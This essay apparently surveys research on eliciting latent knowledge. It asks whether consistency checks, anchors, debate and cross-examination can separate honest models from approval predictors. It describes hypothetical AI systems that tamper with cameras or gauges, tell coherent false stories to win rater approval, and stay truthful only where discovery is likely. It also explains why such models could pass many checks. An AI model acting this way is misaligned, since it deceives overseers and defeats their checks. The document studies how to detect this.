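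If the second set of gauges worked, it would still reveal the crack in this dam, and the approval predictor would report the crack because raters could now see it. The model would remain wrong about any dam where both sets misled people. The Alignment Research Center claims that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

Developers might train a model on increasingly careful judgments, hoping that it will extrapolate from them to the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of competition proposals, raises the concern that the model will instead learn to imitate a rater somewhat more careful than any in its training. It would then make fewer mistakes but would still be wrong wherever that rater could be fooled.

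Training several models separately and checking that they agree does not necessarily help either. If they all learned to predict the same raters, they would agree on the raters' mistakes.

### A reporter that picks one possible world

In the dam example, the imagined rater gives the same answers about two dams that look the same to raters, even if one is cracked and the other is sound. An honest model that knew the difference would answer differently about each. Several entrants in the competition therefore suggested rewarding models whose answers vary more or are harder to predict.

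The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a model that picks one possible world that fits the observations and answers every question as if that world were real. In the dam example, it would pick one of the 910 dams with normal readings and describe that dam. Its answers would vary from case to case, as an honest model's would, and they would never contradict one another, because any particular dam is either cracked or not. The model could base its choice on details of its internal state that are unrelated to whether the real dam has a crack.

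A model that invents answers to win approval might be easier to catch if those answers had to fit with everything else it said. But the Alignment Research Center points out that consistency rules barely restrict facts that have little connection to the other questions, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. An examiner can leave out questions like that, but the problem is much harder to avoid when someone may have tampered with the instruments, because the observations then leave many relevant facts unsettled. One is whether any tampering took place, which may be what the examiner most wants to know.

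### Counting coherent stories

Counting the stories that contain no contradiction shows how much room consistency leaves for error. The answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions can be combined into 2^10 = 1,024 different stories. All of them are consistent but only one is true, so a logical check can't rule out any of the 1,023 false ones. A story picked at random would get only five of the ten answers right on average.

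Connections between the facts reduce the number of coherent stories, as the table shows.

| Connections among the ten facts | Coherent stories |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024 |
| One fact implies one other | 768 |
| The first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on | 11 |
| All ten are true or all ten are false | 2 |

In the third row, if one fact is true, all the later ones must be true. The first true fact therefore determines the whole story, so there are eleven possible stories, including one in which none of the ten facts is true.

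The table supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, since the number of stories falls from 1,024 to 11 or 2 as the facts become more entangled. But even in the last row, the examiner can't determine from logic alone which of the two stories is true. That takes information from outside the model's answers, such as an *anchor*, a related question whose answer the examiner already knows.

In the real world, one fact usually makes another more likely without guaranteeing it, so a false story can be both coherent and plausible. If the raters' evidence makes each of ten independent facts 90% likely, a story that takes the likelier option every time would seem reasonable at every point but have only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of being entirely true.

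The same problem affects contrast-consistent search, because truth is not the only signal inside a model that could reverse when a statement is negated. We could use any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether a certain character in a novel would answer yes. We score the statement 1 and its negation 0 when the character would say yes, and swap the scores when the character would say no. The two scores then always add up to 1. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy this kind of consistency, so satisfying it doesn't show that a feature represents truth.

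### Patterns across many situations

A model that simulates a rater may be coherent about every situation and still produce a strange pattern across several. In one example from the Alignment Research Center's prize results, a thief trying to steal a diamond from a vault hides the theft by putting up a screen in front of the security camera to play a film of the diamond. Putting up the screen takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. The camera records the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames.

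An approval predictor would label the diamond gone after each of the first nine attempts and safe after the tenth. Each answer matches the video, but together they imply that a faster screen saved the diamond. A goodness-tracker would label it gone after all ten.

An examiner who knew that the attempts differed only in speed could recognise this pattern as suspicious. It is harder to turn the idea into a general penalty for models whose answers change suddenly, because a small change in a situation can have large effects. A slight difference in a ball's momentum, for instance, can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. Developers also can't rely on how similar the model's internal representations of two situations are. If the model stores its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning.

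Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler pattern. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault's AI system stops him. The system stops him 1% of the time. In another 1% of cases, it interferes with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. One harmless-looking action raises the chance of interference to 49%. The model predicts this increase, but raters think the chance stays at 1%.

After that action, the diamond appears safe about half the time. When it does, a simulated rater thinks it about equally likely that the system stopped the robber and that the camera is wrong. The rater's estimate of each possibility therefore averages about 25% over all cases with that action, although it would have been 1% before the rater saw the video. The true figures are 1% for stopping the robber and 49% for interference with the camera.

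Under the expected-evidence rule, someone who gives an event a 1% chance should expect their later estimates to average 1%. An average of 25% over many cases shows that the rater's beliefs don't match the process that produced the videos. A second sign of this mismatch is that the simulated rater hardly ever expects both possibilities together, although they are independent.

These examples weaken the case that simulating a rater is enough to pass every check. Christiano and colleagues still suspect that a model could always find some false account that looked consistent. If it couldn't, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but people also rely on other principles, such as trusting simple explanations that have worked before.

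Christiano and colleagues' argument that looking consistent could be easy for the model is more speculative. The effort this takes may depend mainly on how complicated the human picture of the world is, while the effort needed to be honest may depend on how complicated the model's own picture is, since the model has to translate it. If the model's picture were vastly larger, looking consistent could take less effort than being honest. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might give honest answers a large advantage.

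In 2021, Christiano and colleagues also suggested looking at why a model is consistent. A goodness-tracker's answers fit together because its picture of the world contains the relevant connections, whereas a simulated rater's fit together because the model has searched for an explanation that matches the observations. Telling these reasons apart would require looking inside the model. Christiano and colleagues considered this their most exciting approach but admitted that it was still vague.

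### Proofs about what training can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that certain kinds of training can't guarantee an honest model. The paper represents training as a causal diagram that shows which facts affect what the model and its evaluator observe, and what determines the model's reward. The evaluator, which may be a person or an automated system, rewards an answer if it matches its own best guess.

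An honest model gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, whereas an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable. An evaluation simulator is therefore a form of approval predictor. The theorems concern *robustly capable* models, meaning those that earn the highest possible expected reward under every relevant change of circumstances.

The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If a model can learn to predict the mistakes, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. Skimming page 80 of a long proof, as in the earlier example, is a predictable mistake. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the model can't predict when to match them.

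The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. The engineer labels all the training code accurately but would miss subtle bugs in other programs. In training, a model earns the same reward for predicting whether the code is correct as for predicting what the engineer will say. If the training method doesn't favor one model over another that does equally well, it may produce either, so it can't guarantee an honest model.

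Real training methods may have such preferences, for example for simpler models. Christiano and colleagues studied penalties for complexity and computation in the hope that training would then favour the honest policy. But these preferences could also favour the evaluation simulator, and the theorem does not establish how often training would produce either one.

Adding a consistency check to training helps only if it lowers the evaluation simulator's reward. A simulator that answers from one coherent set of probabilities loses no reward on checks that test only for coherence. It would still do as well as an honest policy, so if training could have produced either one without the checks, it could still produce either with them.

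The theorems leave open whether a test could distinguish the two policies after training. The second theorem concerns cases where their answers differ outside training, so there is a difference to find. The examiner would have to find questions that reveal it and recognise the dishonest answers without knowing the truth. Friedl and colleagues neither provide such a test nor rule one out.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that a model gives a single answer, such as "the code is correct", instead of probabilities, so their theorems don't directly cover forecasts. They further assume that the developers and the model describe the world using the same set of facts, so the theorems don't cover models whose concepts differ from ours.

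### Training a model to ignore framing

Developers can already make models less sensitive to some kinds of framing. In *consistency training*, they take a question, add a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a hint about what the user believes, and train the model to behave as it did without the addition. They train on the model's own responses, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

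Irpan, Elson, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of this method, one matching the model's written answers and the other matching its internal activity. Both reduced *sycophancy*, which here means adopting the user's beliefs, equally well. Matching written answers was better at reducing *jailbreaks*, in which someone wraps an inappropriate request in special text to make the model comply.

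The aim has a simple mathematical form, which *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) writes as

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x

where f(x) is the model's answer to question x and g(x) is the question with the irrelevant addition. The equation doesn't mention the truth. A model satisfies it by giving the right answer both times, the answer its raters would endorse both times, or the same nonsense both times.

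Suppose developers trained the approval predictor in the fifty-year dam forecast until its two answers added up to 100%. It might report its own estimate both times, or it might give the answer raters prefer on one question and adjust the other to match. An examiner who saw only the sums couldn't tell which it was doing. Similarly, ArbitrageForecaster removed most negation violations but made the forecasts less accurate.

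Consistency training can even backfire. *Position* mentions further successful work on resisting misleading cues, but also a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy. The experiment used *model organisms*, models that researchers give a known fault in order to study it. The increase may have happened because the models learned to repeat answers that were already sycophantic.

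These results show that training can make a model respond less to hints and special text. They are weaker evidence that training can make a model consistent on questions and their negations, where the two answers have to differ in the right way. Still, developers could apply similar training to any consistency rule they can write down, and a model trained on a rule will probably break it less often, whether its answers track the truth or approval.

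### How much a pass tells the examiner

Whether a pass is reassuring depends on how often each kind of model would fail. Suppose a model is, before the test, equally likely to be an approval predictor or a goodness-tracker. The table uses invented failure rates to show how one result would change the probability that the model is an approval predictor.

| Approval predictors that fail | Goodness-trackers that fail | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
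|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 36% | 67% |
| 10% | 5% | 49% | 67% |
| 0% | 5% | 51% | 0% |

In the first row, 40 of 100 approval predictors and 70 of 100 goodness-trackers pass, so approval predictors make up 36% of the 110 models that pass. In the second row, they make up 49% (90 of 185), so the examiner has learned almost nothing.

A failure is equally strong evidence in both rows, because approval predictors are twice as likely to fail in each. An examiner who knows only that ratio can interpret a failure but not a pass. If consistency training moved models from the first row to the second, failures would be just as informative but much rarer, and the far more common passes would provide almost no evidence.

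In the third row, approval predictors never contradict themselves and goodness-trackers occasionally make mistakes. Passing the check then makes it slightly more likely that the model predicts approval, and failing it would show that the model tracked what was good.

Repeating the test helps only if the results are independent. With the failure rates in the second row, about ten independent passes would lower the probability that the model is an approval predictor as much as one pass does in the first row. But a model that answers every question from one coherent set of probabilities will pass every time. If 90% of approval predictors and 95% of goodness-trackers did this, the probability would still be 49% after a thousand passes.

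## Designing a test that a false story is less likely to pass

To catch a model that answers every question from one coherent false story, an examiner needs a fact known independently of the model's answers. The examiner can use an anchor, a question with a known answer that is logically connected to a question nobody can answer. A wrong answer to the anchor shows that the story is false, while a correct one limits the answers the model can give to the other question without contradicting itself.

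### What a known answer can settle

Suppose the examiner learns that the fifth of the ten yes-or-no facts is true. How much this helps depends on how the facts are connected.

| Connections among the ten facts | Coherent stories before | Coherent stories after | Is the tenth fact settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 512 | No |
| The first implies the second | 768 | 384 | No |
| Each fact implies the next | 11 | 5 | Yes |
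| All ten are true or all ten are false | 2 | 1 | Yes |

If the ten facts were logically unconnected, an examiner who learned nine of them would still have no logical reason to choose between the two answers to the tenth question. A model that got all nine right would show that it knows a lot, but an approval predictor would do equally well if its raters knew those nine answers.

Most real connections are probabilistic. In the example of the dam with stuck gauges, the approval predictor gave an 11% chance that the gauges were stuck, and the goodness-tracker gave 95%. Suppose the examiner tests the gauges and finds them stuck. This result was almost nine times as likely under the goodness-tracker's account, so if the two accounts started out equally credible, the goodness-tracker's now has a 90% chance of being the better one.

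Even with the anchor, the examiner still can't tell whether the dam is cracked. Given that the gauges are stuck, the approval predictor's answers imply a 10% chance of a crack and the goodness-tracker's imply 80%. Both sets of answers are coherent, so the examiner can reject the 10% only by knowing something about how stuck gauges relate to cracks, for example from records showing that most dams with stuck gauges turned out to be cracked.

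A useful anchor also has to be something the raters didn't know. The examiner might get one from a later event or an expensive measurement. New measurements can fail too, as the Alignment Research Center points out. An AI system that had tampered with one set of instruments might find and tamper with the next set. If the examiner asked another AI to design an experiment that would reveal tampering, running the experiment could itself tamper with the instruments. People could allow only experiments they understand, but these might not reveal anything.

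### The linearity test

In some mathematical problems, a few known answers determine all the others. Around 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test that separates what random consistency checks can establish from what requires known answers.

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions, each written as a string of n bits (zeros and ones), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its answers form a *linear* function if

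f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y

where we add strings one position at a time and 1 + 1 = 0. Every linear function works by adding up a fixed selection of the input bits. For example, if f adds the first and third bits, then f(110) = 1, f(011) = 1 and f(101) = 0. This obeys the rule, because 110 + 011 = 101 and 1 + 1 = 0.

The examiner picks x and y at random, asks for the three values, and checks the equation. If the machine's answers differ from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each check fails with a probability of at least ε. If ε is 1%, the machine has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 checks, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the strings. For 50-bit strings, the examiner needs to ask only 900 of more than a million billion possible questions.

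But passing shows only that the answers are close to *some* linear function, and there are 2^n linear functions, because each of the n bits can be included or left out. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a machine could pass every check and still get about half the questions wrong.

Anchors remove this uncertainty. With three bits there are eight linear functions. Suppose the examiner knows that f(110) = 1, f(011) = 0 and f(111) = 1:

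1. Since 111 = 110 + 001, f(001) must be 0.
2. Since 011 = 010 + 001, f(010) must be 0.
3. Since 110 = 100 + 010, f(100) must be 1.

The function therefore returns the first bit, and the examiner can work out all eight answers. Each anchor halved the number of candidates, from eight to four to two to one. The anchors have to be independent, meaning that none is a sum of others. Learning f(101) after f(110) and f(011) would have added nothing, because 101 is the sum of 110 and 011. In general, n independent anchors identify one of the 2^n functions, so with 50 bits, 50 independent anchors determine all the other answers.

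The machine may still depart from its linear function on up to 1% of inputs, and these could include the question the examiner cares about most. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a way around this. To learn f(x) without asking for it directly, the examiner picks a random string r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and adds the two answers. Each question is random on its own, so each has at most a 1% chance of being an exception, and the sum is right at least 98% of the time.

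### Questioning separate copies

An examiner can also question copies of a model that cannot communicate with each other. *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal, uses this idea. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges between them. The debaters break the disagreement into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check.

A dishonest debater can avoid refutation by using ambiguous words. For example, it might claim that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each count is correct under some reading of "between", but the total includes 5 twice.

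Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy called *cross-examination* in *Debate update* (2020). Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent is attacking. If the copy answers that "between 0 and 5" includes 5 and "between 5 and 10" doesn't, the opponent challenges the second claim. If it gives different answers on different occasions, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

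The theory behind this comes from *multi-prover interactive proofs*, which Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced in 1988. A questioner with limited computing power tests a claim by questioning two powerful but untrustworthy *provers* who cannot talk to each other. Suppose they claim that it is possible to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round, the questioner does the following:

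1. Pick a border at random and ask the first prover for the colours of the countries on both sides.
2. Pick one of those two countries at random and ask the second prover for its colour.
3. Accept only if the first prover gave two different colours and the second prover's answer agrees.

A single prover could lie by naming two different colours for whichever border the questioner picked. The second prover sees only one country's name, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, that fixed colouring must give the same colour to both sides of some border. When the questioner picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, so it contradicts the second about at least one of the countries. On a map with 100 borders, the questioner has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching the lie in each round, and a more than 99% chance of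 catching it within 1,000 rounds.

The provers may agree on a strategy before the questioning starts, so the proof works even if they are identical copies of one model. But a coherent approval predictor also has a prearranged story. The colouring test catches the provers because there is no coherent false story about a map that can't be coloured, and because the questioner has the map. Questioning separate copies can't expose a false description of a dam if that description is coherent.

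László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund later proved that two separated provers can convince a questioner of any statement that has a proof of up to exponential length. According to Barnes and Christiano, adding cross-examination lets debate establish the same range of statements in theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found that real debaters' limited computing power matters a great deal, because a dishonest debater can make an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side has a practical way to find.

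Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself and supports this with a standard primality test. The dishonest debater denies it, picks a number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. A judge might see through this example, as they acknowledge, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it.

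The problem also appeared when people debated physics questions. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every question they had studied. The debater keeps choosing plausible supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. After many steps, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to defend almost anything, without knowing which ones are false.

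Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano mapped two, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw when the conclusion is false, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false.

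### New debate protocols in 2025 and 2026

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition precise and drops the earlier requirement that the honest side find the flaw. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into parts. The other, Bob, gives each part a probability, and Alice has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

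Suppose Alice's argument depends on 100 steps, and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being correct. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being correct. Alice can defend it only by showing that a particular step deserves more than 99%. This requirement rules out obfuscated arguments, but also sound ones that depend on every step. The method therefore works only for conclusions that have at least one *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the probability of the whole. An early version defined stability wrongly and had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

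*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time, and ten picks would miss them all only 5% of the time.

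If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, one mistake would make her conclusion false, and ten random picks could easily miss it. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and if he does, she loses. The protocol measures this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 for 66 papers out of 99 and 50 for 50 out of 99. Bob can always pick in a way that gives him at least a 1 in ρ chance of finding a false part.

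If each paper's claim rests on further evidence, the debate can continue through d levels, and one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything at the bottom would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

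In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that a judge can settle a debate about a calculation with a million simple steps by reading about 23 bits of it. One debater writes out every step, and the other points to a single faulty one. They also call this cross-examination, though nobody questions a separate copy. The result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of flaws that neither side can find.

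### Structure that open questions lack

All these methods rely on structure that lets an examiner detect a false conclusion by checking a few small pieces. In the linearity test, an exact equation connects each value to every other. In the map test, every false colouring breaks a rule at some border. In the debate over papers, a false conclusion requires many false parts. The examiner must also be able to check the pieces.

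A question such as whether a treaty will collapse within ten years has little of this structure. The answer depends on elections, economies and personalities, and nobody can write exact equations relating them. Nobody can add a random question to it and subtract the answer afterwards. We could break the forecast into smaller ones, but most would be just as hard to check. One mistaken assumption, such as how a leader would react to sanctions, could also change the conclusion even if most of the smaller forecasts were correct.

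Theories of interactive verification usually represent human judgment as an outside source of answers whose workings are unknown. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites a proof that no single interactive method can verify every computation that consults such a source. The paper avoids this limit in two cases. In one, changing a small share of the human answers doesn't change the conclusion. In the other, the source follows a simple algebraic formula, so that a few of its answers determine the others. People's verdicts are unlikely to follow such a formula, so we probably couldn't work out how judges would decide a tenth bail case from how they decided the first nine.

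The first case is more realistic, since an examiner can ask several people and take the majority answer, which removes random mistakes but not shared ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. A debate's outcome depends on the small claims that people judge at the end, so if everyone misjudges one in the same way, the debate can reach the wrong conclusion without either debater breaking a rule.

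### Checks kept out of training

Even good checks lose their value if developers train the model on them. ArbitrageForecaster, for example, became more consistent on the negation rule it was adjusting for but less consistent overall. The examiner should therefore keep many rules out of training and, once the model is frozen, test it on a random selection of them.

If a model breaks 5% of the rules in a large collection, a random sample of 60 rules has a 95% chance of including at least one that it breaks.

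Developers also need to replace the checks after using them. Suppose a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developers keep submitting new versions until one passes. If the versions' results are independent, at least one of ten faulty versions has a 40% chance of passing. If one does, the developers have selected it for passing the test, even though they never trained on the test.

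Hidden rules catch a model that has learned to satisfy only particular rules, but they miss a model with one coherent false story, which will satisfy even rules it has never seen. Hidden anchors can catch that model unless it predicts them, as it might predict the readings of hidden gauges.

Even then, the model would have a reason to answer truthfully wherever someone might find out. Suppose a capable approval-seeker gains one extra point of approval from a false answer if nobody discovers it and loses nine points if someone does. It gains on average from answering falsely only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Checking a random tenth of the questions would therefore remove the incentive, as long as the model couldn't tell which ones the examiner would check. This doesn't help with questions that nobody will ever be able to check, because the chance of discovery is zero.

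### A controlled experiment

Researchers could directly test whether contradictions reveal approval prediction by choosing a domain where they know the truth and the raters don't. Short computer programs would work well. The researchers could run each program on 1,000 random inputs and record how often it finished without an error. Raters who can't program would then see the program, the model's probability and its explanation, and have one minute to rate the answer.

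The researchers would start with several copies of one pretrained model and give them the same questions and the same amount of training, but different rewards:

- The truth-trained model earns a reward for accurate probabilities, measured by a proper scoring rule.
- The rater-trained model earns a reward for answers that raters approve of, with each rater seeing one question at a time.
- The cross-checked model also earns a reward for approval, but raters sometimes see two related answers together and can mark down contradictions.

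An untrained copy would show which framing effects were already present before the training.

The researchers would also have to measure the raters' own framing effects. They would show each rater an answer to only one of two related questions, such as "Will this program finish without an error?" and "Will it hit an error?" For each question, they would then find the probability that raters approved of most. If that was 0.70 for the first question and 0.60 for the second, the raters' gap would be 0.30, the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.

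The models would then answer related questions about new programs in separate conversations. The arbitrage metric would measure the size of the violations. To measure their direction, the researchers would plot the model's gap for each pair of questions against the raters' gap. A slope of 1 would mean that the model fully reproduced the raters' framing effects, and a slope of 0 would mean that its contradictions were unrelated to theirs.

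The test might not need many questions. If a model's gaps varied by about 0.15 for unrelated reasons, and training on raters' verdicts shifted the average by 0.05, about 140 pairs of questions per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The 0.15 and 0.05 are guesses, and the raters' verdicts would probably cost far more to collect than the models' answers.

Programs also provide anchors. If program B begins by running program A and stops when A hits an error, B can't succeed more often than A. An examiner who knows that A succeeds 30% of the time can reject any model that gives B a success rate above 30%. The researchers could release a few such facts at a time and record how many it takes to tell the models apart.

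### Results that would support or sink the method

The rater-trained model would probably contradict itself more often simply because it learned from less consistent data, since correct answers are consistent and the raters' verdicts may not be. A difference in how often the models contradict themselves would therefore prove little on its own. The experiment should also compare the direction of the contradictions, and it should repeat the training on models of several sizes because the method is meant for models more capable than any that people can check.

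| Result | What it would mean for the method |
|---|---|
| The rater-trained model's gaps follow the raters' at every size, and the truth-trained model's don't | Strong support |
| The gaps follow the raters' in small models but disappear in large ones | It works only on models that least need it |
| All the models, including the untrained copy, show the same gaps | Contradictions come from pretraining and don't reveal approval prediction |
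| The rater-trained model contradicts itself more, but in no particular direction | Contradictions may reveal poor training but not its goal |
| The cross-checked model is as consistent as the truth-trained one but less accurate | Consistency alone fails, and only anchors could help |

The cross-checked model matters most because it comes closest to a capable approval-seeker. If its contradictions disappeared while its answers still followed the raters' mistakes, passing a consistency check would be weak evidence about any model whose developers had penalised contradictions. The method would have passed a much harder test if the contradictions persisted on rules the raters had never compared.

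The researchers could also test the examiner. They could train 20 models, tossing a coin to decide whether to reward each one for accuracy or for approval, and then ask an examiner who doesn't know the results of the tosses to identify each model's reward from its answers. An examiner who was guessing would have only about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. The test would measure how often the method mistakes one kind of model for the other, which its users need to know.

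### The nearest experiments so far

In the closest published experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". The experiment covered 12 subjects, each with its own rule for Bob's mistakes. In arithmetic, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 10 + 20 = 40.

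Bob's arithmetic is a good example of a false story that is hard to catch. We can check whether he gets the same total however the numbers are grouped:

- (10 + 10) + 20 becomes 30 + 20, which he says is 60.
- 10 + (10 + 20) becomes 10 + 40, which he also says is 60.

He passes when totals have two digits, because his rule adds an extra 10 each time. But he fails when totals reach three digits, because the first digit then stands for hundreds. He would make (50 + 50) + 20 equal 320 and 50 + (50 + 20) equal 230. An anchor exposes his error immediately, since he thinks that 20 + 0 is 30.

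Mallen and colleagues used *probes*, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, rather than looking for contradictions like these in its answers. Probes could complement consistency checks. The best kind, trained on Alice's easy questions with known answers, closed 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard questions. Contrast-consistent search, which relies on consistency instead of known answers, closed 54% when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when trained on Alice's and Bob's questions together. Known answers seem to have helped here as well, though these figures are averages and results differed greatly between subjects.

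To test approval prediction, an experiment most needs human raters whose framing effects a model could learn. This experiment has none, because Bob's mistakes come from fixed rules. The model also switches between Alice and Bob based on a name in the prompt, whereas an approval predictor would have no such label.

The researchers would have to check what their models know. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to lie could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. A lie detector may fail on such a model because there is no lie to detect. Cooney built 13 models whose written reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs. Detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these than on models that were only told to lie, so an experiment on approval prediction should train its models instead of prompting them to play a part.

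The program experiment would face the same problem. If the rater-trained model labeled a faulty program as working, it might be predicting approval, or it might have failed to understand the code. The researchers could briefly train a copy of the model on correct answers and see whether its accuracy on unseen programs quickly rose to the truth-trained model's level. If it did, the model probably already had the knowledge. If it didn't, the original mistake could have been ordinary ignorance, and the contradictions would be much harder to interpret.
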